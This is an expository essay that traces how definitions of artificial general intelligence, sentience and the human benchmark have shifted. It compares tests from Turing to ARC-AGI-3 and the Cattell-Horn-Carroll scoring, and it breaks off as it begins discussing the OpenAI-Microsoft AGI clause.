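# Changing meanings of artificial general intelligence, sentience and humanity in expert and public debate

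## What it means for a definition to change

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine whose abilities are broad rather than narrow, and most people who use the term compare those abilities with humans'. There is little agreement beyond that. Researchers, companies and lawyers define the term by different tests, which have changed over the years. The meaning of sentience, which in current philosophy is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, is also unsettled, as is the meaning of "human" when people use it as a standard for machines. Two people who disagree about whether AGI has arrived may therefore disagree about the machine, the word, or both.

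When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, and he closed the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs a series of tests called ARC-AGI, tested the same model. Its report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives a score of 99.9% and calls the results a major milestone, but adds that even a perfect score would not be "proof of achieving AGI".

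Nobody disputed the 99.9% figure, which OpenAI also cites in its own announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, but the standards differed. ARC Prize had a written definition, whereas Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept" in a press account quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). OpenAI itself made no official declaration, as Horne's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) points out.

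### The four parts of a definition

A usable definition of AGI has four adjustable parts: what is measured, the threshold (the level of performance that counts as enough), the comparator (the humans who serve as the standard), and the test conditions, such as how much time, money, help and software the machine may use. Everyday definitions leave most of these unstated. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) finds at least three unstated choices in the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks": which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort. The phrase also leaves open how much better the machine must be.

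*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is more specific than most definitions. It defines AGI as an AI at least as versatile and proficient in its thinking as a well-educated adult. It measures ten mental abilities, including reasoning, vision, working memory and the storing of new long-term memories, drawn from a theory that psychologists built on a century of ability testing. Each ability counts for a tenth of the total score, and an AI must reach 100% to qualify. The comparison is with one well-educated person, not the pooled knowledge of all such people. Physical skill and economic value do not count. The test conditions are the least precise part, because the definition lists tasks instead of fixing a set of questions, and lets testers supplement them with the best evaluations available at the time. Two careful testers could presumably arrive at different totals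 for the same machine.

Changing any one part of a definition, such as what it measures, can reverse the verdict on whether a system qualifies. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) points out that Google's search engine has beaten every individual person at recalling specific facts for at least a decade, so under a definition that measured only recall, AGI would have arrived long ago. Other definitions are based on how a system thinks rather than on its results. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) separates human-level intelligence, which is thinking as well as people do, from human-like intelligence, which is thinking by comparable processes. A higher test score alone would not change the mind of someone who cares about the process.

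According to *Pathways to AGI*, the comparator in AI companies' published definitions could be the best human at a task, a randomly chosen human or the average of all humanity, and the threshold could be success on all tasks, most tasks or only some. These options combine into nine different tests, even before anyone specifies what counts as a task. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) goes further and rejects "human-level" as a basis for a theoretical definition, because people differ too much in culture, schooling and access to tools for the phrase to have a fixed reference point. This seems too strong for practical purposes, since school examiners also have to pick a reference population, and their results are usable as long as they say which one they picked. ARC Prize does specify its reference population. It tested about 500 members of the public and used the median number of moves among those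 who completed each level as its baseline. That figure excludes people who gave up, so the comparator is the typical successful player, which is a higher standard than the typical participant.

Test conditions get the least attention, but they greatly affected Astra's score. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, which a model plays through software called a harness. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write down. A second harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. At the same setting for reasoning effort, Astra scored 54.8% with the first and 99.9% with the second. Its best result in the standard harness, at a higher setting, was 62.7%. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness, but the figure in OpenAI's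 announcement comes from the second. Both choices have merit. The standard harness tests every company's model under the same conditions, while the second shows what a model can do with the memory features its maker designed for it, and people also keep their train of thought between moves.

### Five kinds of apparent change

The complaint that "the meaning of AGI keeps changing" can refer to at least five different things.

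- The word acquires a new sense. Someone who used "AGI" for a broadly capable machine starts using it for a conscious one.
- The sense stays the same and the threshold moves up or down. A company that asked for human-level results on half of all office tasks now asks for nine tenths.
- Different communities use different senses at the same time. A psychologist means a full set of human mental abilities, while an economist in the next building means a machine that can replace most workers.
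- People use the word more or less often. Twice as many press releases mention AGI this year, and they mean by it exactly what last year's did.
- People change their beliefs about the world while the meaning stays fixed. A forecaster tries a new model and moves the expected date of AGI from 2060 to 2040, without touching the definition.

A thought experiment helps to tell a change of meaning from a change of belief. Given a full description of one machine, would the speaker have called it AGI five years ago, and would they call it AGI now? If the answers differ, the speaker's definition has changed. If the answers are the same and only the expected date has changed, the speaker has revised their view of how hard such a machine is to build.

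The line between a new sense and a higher threshold is less clear. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that many people now say "AGI" when they mean superintelligence, or when they are really asking whether a machine is conscious or has a soul. Consciousness is plainly a new sense, but superintelligence could be either a new sense or a higher threshold. Musser treats the level of intelligence as separate from its generality. Pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models, the text-generating systems behind today's chatbots, were general but barely articulate. Demanding superhuman performance therefore adds a new requirement if "AGI" used to mean generality alone, but only raises the threshold if it used to mean generality at the human level.

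Accusations of moving the goalposts are hard to judge for a related reason. A person who once said that some feat would prove general intelligence, and who is unimpressed when a machine performs it, may have raised the threshold or may have learned that the feat requires less intelligence than everyone supposed. The best evidence is what the person said beforehand. ARC Prize warned when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it did not change its standard when it refused to declare AGI in September 2026. It did change one belief. It had expected that people would continue to need fewer moves than machines, but Astra, in the more generous harness, used fewer than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize kept its definition of AGI, the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". But it also builds a harder test each time models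 catch up, so anyone who mistakes the test for the definition will think the standard for AGI keeps rising.

Differences between communities can look like change over time. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) warns that the growing familiarity of "AGI" gives an illusion of shared understanding, which also misleads anyone who measures usage. If a collection of texts contains mostly research papers in its early years and mostly newspapers later, the average meaning of "AGI" in it will drift even if no researcher or journalist changes how they use the term. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* (2024) noted that the term was appearing more and more in press releases, interviews and computer science papers, but more frequent use does not by itself show whether its meaning there had changed.

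### Intelligence, consciousness and sentience

Definitions of AGI usually concern what a machine can do, while sentience concerns whether it feels anything. Several related terms blur this distinction. *Artificial Consciousness as Interface Representation* (2025) uses "intelligence" to mean competence in pursuing goals. AGI is broad intelligence. Sapience is the capacity to think and reason, which fiction and everyday speech often call sentience. A system could be intelligent, generally intelligent or sapient without our knowing whether it has experiences.

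Phenomenal consciousness is having experiences of any kind. Philosophers, borrowing a phrase from Thomas Nagel, say there is "something it is like" to be a system that has it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes this from access consciousness, Ned Block's term for having information available for reasoning, reflection and controlling action. The paper also distinguishes both from sentience, which is experience with a valence, such as pleasure or suffering. The philosopher Jonathan Birch described valenced experience on the 80,000 Hours podcast as "anything that feels bad or feels good".

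Sentience requires phenomenal consciousness, as *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) states. This is true by definition, because to feel pain is already to have an experience. But a mind could be conscious without being sentient if, for example, it saw patches of colour and found none of them pleasant or unpleasant. Birch thinks a being could also have feelings with little or no sapience, or capacity for thought, according to Leonardo's *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), a review of Birch's book of the same name. *Artificial Consciousness as Interface Representation* suggests a brain organoid, a small piece of brain tissue grown in a laboratory, as an example of consciousness with little intelligence, and a superintelligent machine as an example of high intelligence with little consciousness.

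These are possible in principle, but nobody has shown that each of them exists. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) gives a more ordinary example of intelligence without consciousness, a program that solves calculus problems better than most people but that few would say has an inner life. The example is convincing, but it covers only a narrow program and relies on people's reluctance to attribute an inner life to it. No definition settles whether a machine could have the full breadth of human ability and still experience nothing.

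### Equivocation

Where a word has several senses, an argument can slip from one to another on the way to its conclusion. The name for this is equivocation. Texas State University's *Equivocation* describes it as the use of a key term with one meaning in one part of an argument and a different meaning in another part. One of its examples runs: laws imply lawgivers, there are laws in nature, therefore nature has a lawgiver. Here is a version about AGI:

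1. AGI exists, since current systems outperform most people on a wide range of tests.
2. AGI will transform the economy, since it can do most people's jobs.
3. Therefore a transformation of the economy is on its way.

An argument may use "AGI" to mean machines that do well on tests in one line and machines that replace workers in the next. Replacing "AGI" with the intended definition each time shows that the argument also assumes that machines that do well on tests can do most jobs. That assumption may well be true, but it is an empirical claim and needs its own evidence. Forecasts of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, are especially prone to this mistake.

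Aguilera Briones examines a subtler case, in which the meaning of the comparison changes. The argument is that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues also use a well-educated adult as the comparator, but they require a machine to match that adult across the whole range of abilities, while this argument counts only the tasks where the machine does better. The comparison makes the argument more persuasive because it sounds demanding, although the standard applied is lenient. Aguilera Briones does not conclude that the claim is false. A defender can reply that the strict definitions are too demanding, since a machine that does most of what an educated adult gets paid for hardly needs the adult's memory as well. That is a fair argument for choosing one definition over another, and Aguilera Briones asks only that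 people make it openly.

People can make the same mistake with the word "conscious". *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) says that AI systems may already have some access consciousness, because they can report on some of their internal states and seem to have some control over them. Someone who then argues that conscious beings can suffer, so these systems can too, has switched the meaning of "conscious" from access consciousness to sentience.

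Most slips of this kind do not require bad faith. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) uses "polysemy" for a single word with several related senses, and treats ordinary polysemy as innocent and unavoidable. It calls polysemy strategic when speakers benefit from the rich everyday sense of a term and can retreat to a narrow technical one when challenged. Even then, the paper argues, speakers need not intend to deceive, so the label describes the effect of their usage and does not prove their motives.

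### What different kinds of evidence can reveal

No single kind of evidence can detect all five kinds of change. Scholarly definitions often state their parts openly, which makes changes in a threshold or comparator easier to see, but they record what scholars propose, and other people may use the term quite differently. Company documents and contracts show which definition an organisation formally accepted, and laws show which one binds everybody within a jurisdiction. Large text collections are good for measuring how often a term is used and, through the words that occur near it, for detecting new senses. They are poor at detecting changes in thresholds, because an author who doubles the required score may keep using the same vocabulary. Surveys can separate belief from meaning if researchers repeat a question with the same definition printed in it, though respondents may still interpret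 that definition in their own ways. In experiments, researchers can change one feature of an imagined machine at a time to find out which features make people apply the word. Public announcements that AGI has arrived show which standard a speaker applies to a real system, if the speaker names one.

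## How researchers have defined artificial general intelligence since 1950

Researchers had been proposing standards for general machine intelligence for almost fifty years before the phrase "artificial general intelligence" appeared in 1997. When they proposed a new standard, they usually criticized an older one, and they made each standard more precise by leaving out the mind, learning, paid work or breadth.

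### Conversation, action and minds, 1950 to 1980

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think with the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to decide which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years a machine would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes. Later writers called the game the "Turing test" and treated the prediction as its pass mark. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, considers this a misreading because Turing meant the game mainly as a device in a philosophical argument. Chollet also objects to the test because it leaves the definition of intelligence to judges who have no clear definition of their own.

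A machine passes the imitation game if it fools the interrogator, whether or not it has a mind or can learn. Turing's paper suggested that machines might learn as children do, but a machine with all its answers prepared in advance could still win.

Chollet identifies two traditions in later definitions of AI. In 1968, Marvin Minsky described the field as the science of getting machines to do "tasks that would require intelligence if done by humans". John McCarthy, as a later researcher paraphrased him, wanted machines to do tasks "they have never seen and have not been prepared for beforehand". A chess program meets Minsky's description but not McCarthy's, because it is built for a task known in advance.

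Allen Newell and Herbert Simon used the phrase "general intelligent action" in a 1976 paper on computer science as an empirical subject. They meant intelligence of the same scope as human action, which covers far more than conversation. In any real situation, such a system would behave in ways that suit its goals and adapt to the circumstances, within some limits of speed and complexity. They hypothesized that a system able to store and manipulate symbols has the necessary and sufficient means for such action, but they set no threshold for deciding whether a system had achieved it.

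In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle returned to the question of whether computers can have minds. He defined "strong AI" as the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind and understands things, and "weak AI" as the view that computers are only useful tools for studying the mind. To argue against strong AI, he imagined someone who knows no Chinese, alone in a room, answering written questions in Chinese by following a rule book. The answers convince people outside, but the person inside understands none of them. If the argument is sound, no performance test could establish strong AI, because the person in the room could pass it without understanding Chinese.

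"Strong AI", Searle's name for a thesis about minds, later also came to mean a level of ability. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, note that the computer scientist Nils Nilsson was using it alongside "human-level artificial intelligence" by 2005. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, also use "strong" AI for the quest to build generally intelligent machines.

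### The term AGI and the employment test, 1997 to 2007

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the first use of "AGI" to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud on nanotechnology and international security. Gubrud used the term for systems that would rival or surpass the human brain "in complexity and speed", reason with general knowledge, and be usable in essentially any phase of operations that would otherwise need a human intelligence. The brain's complexity and speed are physical properties, and later definitions rarely mention them.

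Few people noticed Gubrud's paper. In 2001 Shane Legg, who did not know of it, came up with the same phrase for a book that Ben Goertzel was preparing. (Legg is one of Burnell's co-authors, so this account comes partly from Legg himself.) The book, which Goertzel edited with Cassio Pennachin, appeared in 2007. It describes AGI as systems with "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control" that can solve varied, complex problems and learn to solve problems that were unknown when the system was built. Unlike Gubrud's definition, this one includes self-understanding and sets no human standard. "AGI" therefore had two quite different definitions within ten years of its first appearance, long before companies had any stake in it.

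Nilsson explicitly proposed his 2005 employment test as a replacement for the Turing test. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) quotes its main condition, that AI programs "must be able to perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans". Short of that, the fraction of jobs that machines can do acceptably measures progress. The test needs no interrogator, but it requires a list of jobs fixed at some date, because a job that machines take over soon stops being one that humans ordinarily perform. The fraction alone does not distinguish one machine that can do all the jobs from a collection of programs that each do one. The test also excludes unpaid work, such as bringing up one's own children, as does OpenAI's 2018 charter, which refers to "economically valuable work".

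### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a measure that would apply to a person, a dog or a program. They condensed a large collection of expert definitions into the statement that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then expressed each part of it mathematically.

An agent acts, and its environment responds with an observation and a reward, which is a number. The agent's only goal is to collect as much reward as it can. Legg and Hutter chose rewards for the reason that animal trainers use treats: nobody can explain the task to a dog, and a machine may not understand language either. By deciding what earns a reward, a tester can express a game, a puzzle or a job in this form. The agent's universal intelligence is

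Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E.

- π (pi) is the agent, a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, a number from 0 to 1.
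- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.
- Σ means "add up", and Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all carry the same weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler ones, following Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation that fits the data is preferable. Their example is an intelligence-test question in which people must say what number follows 2, 4, 6, 8. People answer 10, although a more complicated formula also fits the four numbers and gives 58.

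Suppose, with invented numbers, that there were only two environments. One is a button game that rewards the agent for pressing two buttons alternately. It takes 3 bits to describe, so its weight is 2^(−3), or 0.125. The other is chess, which takes 10 bits, so its weight is 2^(−10), or about 0.001. A chess computer with an expected reward of 1 at chess and 0.1 at the button game scores 0.125 × 0.1 + 0.001 × 1, or about 0.0135. A simple learner with an expected reward of 0.8 at the button game and 0 at chess scores 0.125 × 0.8, or 0.1, about seven times as much. Legg and Hutter similarly rank IBM's chess computer Deep Blue below a basic program that keeps a table of which actions have paid off and usually repeats the best one, because Deep Blue cannot exploit even trivial patterns outside chess.

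The result depends on the programming language used to measure K. If another language described chess in 3 bits and the button game in 10, the chess computer would score far higher. Legg and Hutter reply that changing the language lengthens any description by at most a fixed number of bits, and that this number is small for reasonable languages. In the example, though, seven bits are enough to reverse the ranking. The measure is probably more reliable for comparing agents that differ across many environments than for comparing two agents that specialize in different tasks.

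Universal intelligence does not use humans as a benchmark or set a threshold for intelligence. Legg and Hutter suggest that people might not score especially well, because much of the brain is specialised for processing information from human senses. AIXI, a theoretical agent that always takes the action with the greatest expected future reward, would get the highest possible score. No computer could run AIXI or calculate Kolmogorov complexity (K), which the measure relies on, exactly. Legg and Veness tried to approximate the measure in 2011, and acknowledged that building a practical test from it "is not straightforward".

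According to Legg and Hutter, the most common objection was that an equation obviously could not define intelligence. Other critics gave specific arguments. Ned Block had imagined a machine that converses perfectly by looking up every reply in a gigantic table, which seems to involve no intelligence. Legg and Hutter accept that such a table could score highly on their measure, but they don't consider this a problem because they want a machine that succeeds in many environments, however it works. They answer Searle similarly, saying that understanding matters if it affects performance, in which case their measure already includes it. Their position is consistent, but it settles by definition the question Searle and Block were asking, which was whether a machine could perform well without understanding or intelligence.

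*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The objection is serious because an agent's score depends heavily on how the environments are weighted. Without the razor, another set of weights would be just as legitimate, and the two-environment example shows how easily different weights can change which agent scores higher.

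### Skill-acquisition efficiency

Chollet objects that developers with unlimited training data or built-in knowledge can reach almost any level of skill at a given task without making a machine that can handle a new one. We can infer general intelligence from a person's excellent chess, because nobody is born knowing the game and the player must have used a general ability to learn it. The same inference fails for a chess program, because its skill reflects the intelligence of its programmers.

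Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. In simplified form, each task contributes

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience),

and the system's intelligence is the average over a stated set of tasks, with more weight on the more valuable ones. The system first trains on a task and produces a finished program, and the program then faces new situations without further help. Skill is how well the program does in those situations. Priors are the share of the solution that was in the system before training, and experience is the relevant new information that it received during training. Generalisation difficulty, a number from 0 to 1, is the share of the solution that neither the training situations nor the system's starting state would supply. The full formula also averages over the different courses of training that the system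 might go through.

Suppose three hypothetical systems all reach a skill of 1 on the same task, so that each one's score is its generalisation difficulty divided by the sum of its priors and experience. A quick learner with priors of 0.1, experience of 0.2 and a generalisation difficulty of 0.6 scores 0.6 ÷ 0.3, or 2. A slower learner with the same priors and difficulty needs experience of 0.5, so it scores 0.6 ÷ 0.6, or 1. The makers of the third system built in nearly the whole solution, so its priors are 0.9 and its difficulty is only 0.05. With experience of 0.1, it scores 0.05 ÷ 1, or 0.05. The three would be equal on Nilsson's test, because an employer would see the same work from each.

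Chollet measures these quantities by the lengths of the shortest programs, as Legg and Hutter do, so nobody can calculate them exactly. ARC, the first set of puzzles in the ARC-AGI series, is the practical substitute. For a fair comparison with people, its puzzles assume only knowledge that humans seem to have from birth: that objects persist and move as wholes, that some things pursue goals, and the basics of number and geometry. Aguilera Briones reports that the best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24% of the private puzzles, which people solve easily. A year later GPT-6 Astra scored almost perfectly on a newer test in the series.

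The speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) likes the definition but doubts that the whole intuitive notion of intelligence reduces to it, granting only that learning efficiently is one way in which intelligence shows itself. Chollet had made no larger claim, and had offered the definition as a useful guide for research, one of many that might be valid. A more practical gap is that the definition measures efficiency only in terms of information. A system that uses a million times as much electricity as another, but learns from the same examples, gets the same score. Chollet says other versions of the definition could include computing power, time, energy and risk.

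### Levels of AGI

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, replaced the yes-or-no question of whether a system is AGI with a grid. They examined nine earlier formulations, including Turing's, Searle's and Gubrud's, and drew six principles from them, which the Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises. A definition should concern what a system can do rather than how it does it, and cover both generality and performance. It should focus on cognitive tasks, including learning new skills, and not require a body. A system with the necessary abilities should qualify even if nobody has deployed it. The test tasks should be ones that people value in real life, and the definition should mark stages of progress instead of a single endpoint.

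One side of the grid has six levels of performance:

- Level 0, no AI.
- Level 1, emerging: equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better.
- Level 2, competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults.
- Level 3, expert: at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults.
- Level 4, virtuoso: at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults.
- Level 5, superhuman: better than every human.

The other side of the grid has two columns, narrow and general. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reprints the grid, with Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo at the virtuoso level in the narrow column. Morris and colleagues rated the leading chatbots of 2023 as "emerging AGI". Aguilera Briones notes that what most earlier writers meant by AGI corresponds to the next level, "competent AGI", which no public system had reached at the time. Readers could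 easily mistake the "emerging AGI" label for a 2023 announcement by Google DeepMind that AGI had been achieved.

*Defining AI Agents* (2026) adds that this framework explicitly does not require consciousness or sentience, and that it disregards deployment because laws, ethics or safety concerns may keep a capable system off the market. Disregarding deployment sets it apart from any standard that requires machines to have taken over actual jobs. The framework again includes learning, but as one task among many rather than as what it measures.

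The generality side lacks the precision of the performance side. *Defining AI Agents* reports a 2025 critique by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, who object to having only two values, narrow and general, and propose five levels of generality based on how many kinds of task a system has mastered. This would be an improvement, although somebody would still have to decide what counts as one kind of task. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues question the exclusion of physical tasks. Morris and colleagues do not explain this exclusion, and physical tasks are no harder to test than mental ones. Hendrycks and colleagues also leave out physical skill, but explain that they want to measure the mind and not the quality of the sensors and motors attached to it.

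### The Cattell-Horn-Carroll definition

By October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues could complain that AGI had become "a constantly moving goalpost". They tried to fix it in place with ten mental abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which takes its name from three psychologists. The theory rests on factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. Out of a possible 10 points for each ability, these were the published scores for two OpenAI models:

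| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 gained 30 points, none of which came from memory storage, memory retrieval or speed. Its zero for storage means that the 2025 model could not retain what it learned from one day to the next in the way the test requires. Because the pass mark is 100%, an excellent mathematics score cannot make up for that zero. The equal weights therefore affect the reported progress but not whether a model passes.

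Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that psychologists use "general intelligence" to mean the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others, not the number of abilities a person has. Krakauer looked for the same pattern in AI systems, using 39 language models from 2019 to 2025 and 14 tests. For the 19 models with complete results on five main tests, a single factor accounted for 90% of the variation in scores, compared with 40 to 60% in typical studies of people. In the psychologists' sense, AI models became less general as they became more capable. On a set of four tests, the share explained by a single factor fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% for those released after September 2024, when companies began to train models specially for reasoning.

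Krakauer acknowledges that the fall rests on only four models in the last period. The earlier figures were high partly because each new model was better than the last at nearly everything. The percentage also describes a group of models, so it cannot establish whether any one of them is an AGI. Every model in a group could lack long-term memory, for example, and their scores could still be perfectly correlated. Hendrycks and colleagues took their list of abilities from psychology but did not adopt its meaning of "general". That seems reasonable for their purpose, but it means their score is not a machine's equivalent of IQ.

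Burnell and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, criticize both Chollet's and Hendrycks's approaches for not covering all of human thinking and for comparing machines with humans weakly. Their own framework of March 2026 has ten parts, like Hendrycks's, but it includes attention, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking) and has no separate entry for mathematics. A representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would take the same tests as the machine, with the same instructions and tools. The result would be a profile of ten percentiles instead of a total score.

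A machine that beats the median person on all ten abilities is described as able to match at least half of the sample. That understates the achievement, because few people are above the median on all ten. If the abilities were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be. Because the abilities are correlated, the proportion is higher, but still well below half.

### The definitions side by side

| Year | Source | Unit measured | Threshold | Comparator |
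|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | Turing | Passing for a person in typed conversation | Interrogator right at most 70% of the time after five minutes (originally a prediction) | A human player |
| 1976 | Newell and Simon | Goal-directed, adaptive behaviour in real situations | None stated | The scope of human action |
| 1980 | Searle, "strong AI" | Having a mind | Real understanding | None |
| 1997 | Gubrud | Complexity, speed, general knowledge and usefulness | Rivals or surpasses the brain; usable in nearly any operation | The human brain |
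| 2005 | Nilsson | Jobs that machines can do | Acceptable performance; the fraction of jobs shows progress | Human workers |
| 2007 | Goertzel and Pennachin | Solving and learning to solve varied problems; self-understanding | "Reasonable degree" | None |
| 2007 | Legg and Hutter | Expected reward across all computable environments | None; a continuous scale | None |
| 2019 | Chollet | Efficiency in acquiring skills | None; a continuous scale | Humans, with the same inborn knowledge |
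| 2023 | Morris and colleagues | Performance on a wide range of cognitive tasks | 50th, 90th or 99th percentile, or better than everyone | Skilled adults at most levels |
| 2025 | Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten mental abilities | 100% | A well-educated adult |
| 2026 | Burnell and colleagues | Ten faculties, scored separately | No single pass mark | Adults with a secondary education |

Aguilera Briones groups definitions of AGI by the unit they measure, and that unit affects whether a system counts as AGI. One claim is that existing systems were AGI because they outperformed a well-educated adult on many tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, this claim held up only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under the Levels of AGI, the psychological definition and Chollet's. It could not be judged under the economic definitions without evidence that machines were replacing workers.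 Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone and says that others need to repeat it, but the pattern is plausible because the entries in the third column have so little in common.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues sort definitions by the values behind them. Philosophers call intelligence a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates, like health. To call behaviour intelligent is partly to approve of it, so anyone who defines AGI has to decide which abilities are worth having. One choice in their taxonomy is whether to use economic value as the standard, as Nilsson does, and as Mustafa Suleyman does in proposing that a machine should turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. Another is whether a machine needs a body. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, suggested sending a machine into an average American home to make coffee. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI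 research* lists a 2022 proposal by Gary Marcus that a single system should manage three of five tasks, one of which is the coffee test. A third choice is whether a machine's processes must be human-like or only its results matter.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that values shape even definitions that begin as neutral measuring tools. Morris and colleagues, for instance, set out to provide a common language, then reject purely economic standards because people value other things too. That is a value judgement, but they make it openly, which is much of what Blili-Hamelin and colleagues ask for.

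### Whether "general" has a fixed meaning

Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, argue that human intelligence is not general at all. People are good at what evolution prepared them for and cannot perceive most of what they are bad at. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but software that is not hard to write plays much better, so he is good only by human standards. They therefore consider it inconsistent to define generality by human abilities.

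Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They say the brain can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both sides may well be right, since they make different assumptions about the brain's resources.

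Goldfeder and colleagues also dismiss Legg and Hutter's measure as unachievable, citing the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no single method is best for every problem. Legg and Hutter had addressed the theorem in 2007, pointing out that it assumes all environments count equally, whereas their measure gives them different weights. The measure is also a scale without a pass mark, so it can be useful even if nothing ever reaches the top. Goldfeder and colleagues would replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do and can also do tasks that people cannot. But someone would still have to list which tasks are important, just as someone has to list which tasks a system must do to count as general.

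*The Relativity of AGI* argues mathematically that the claim that a system is AGI is neither true nor false unless it specifies a set of tasks, how often each kind comes up, how to score performance, and what resources the system may use. For example, "a machine that can solve any problem", taken literally, would have to solve problems that no algorithm can solve. If "any" is not meant literally, the meaning of the definition depends on which problems are chosen.

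The paper also argues that a very small change in the mix of tasks can make a system lose its status as an AGI. If a machine must succeed on 95% of tasks and manages exactly that, changing one task in a hundred from a kind it can do to a kind it cannot lowers its score to 94%, and it is no longer an AGI. This is true of any pass mark and is a good reason to publish the score along with the verdict. According to a further theorem, no computable procedure can correctly certify every case of AGI. Legg and Hutter in effect answer this when they compare intelligence with randomness. Nobody can prove by testing that a sequence of numbers is random, but statisticians test for many kinds of regularity and get useful answers. Evaluators of AI can do the same, provided that they say which tasks they tried.

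### Definitions and ordinary usage

Published definitions of AGI come from people who wanted to make the term precise, and they are not typical of the people who use it. Aguilera Briones's survey narrows the sample further by scoring only definitions precise enough to show what they measure. It excludes rhetorical uses with no measurable content, which may be the most common. By contrast, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues include accounts of "human-level AI" that never mention AGI, which is reasonable when tracing the idea but reveals less about how the word has been used. Burnell and colleagues observe that people often use "AGI" as shorthand for various kinds of highly capable AI, but do not say how many people do so or which kinds those people have in mind. The definitions in the table cannot answer those questions either. Learning what a journalist or an office worker means by AGI requires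 reading what they write or asking them.

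## Definitions of AGI in company documents and contracts

For years, the definition of AGI had commercial consequences for OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest early investor. Under their agreements, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology would shrink or end once OpenAI achieved AGI. The companies therefore needed to agree on what AGI meant and who could declare that it had been achieved.

### Tracing a definition through documents

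The method is to collect every dated version of a definition, check each against a copy outside the company's control, and compare them. Willison (2026) did this in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* for the part of OpenAI and Microsoft's agreement that depended on AGI. The evidence includes terms that the companies or a court have published, journalists' descriptions of unpublished documents, and conclusions that readers have drawn from the wording. These need separate labels because a reported term may be incomplete and a conclusion may be wrong.

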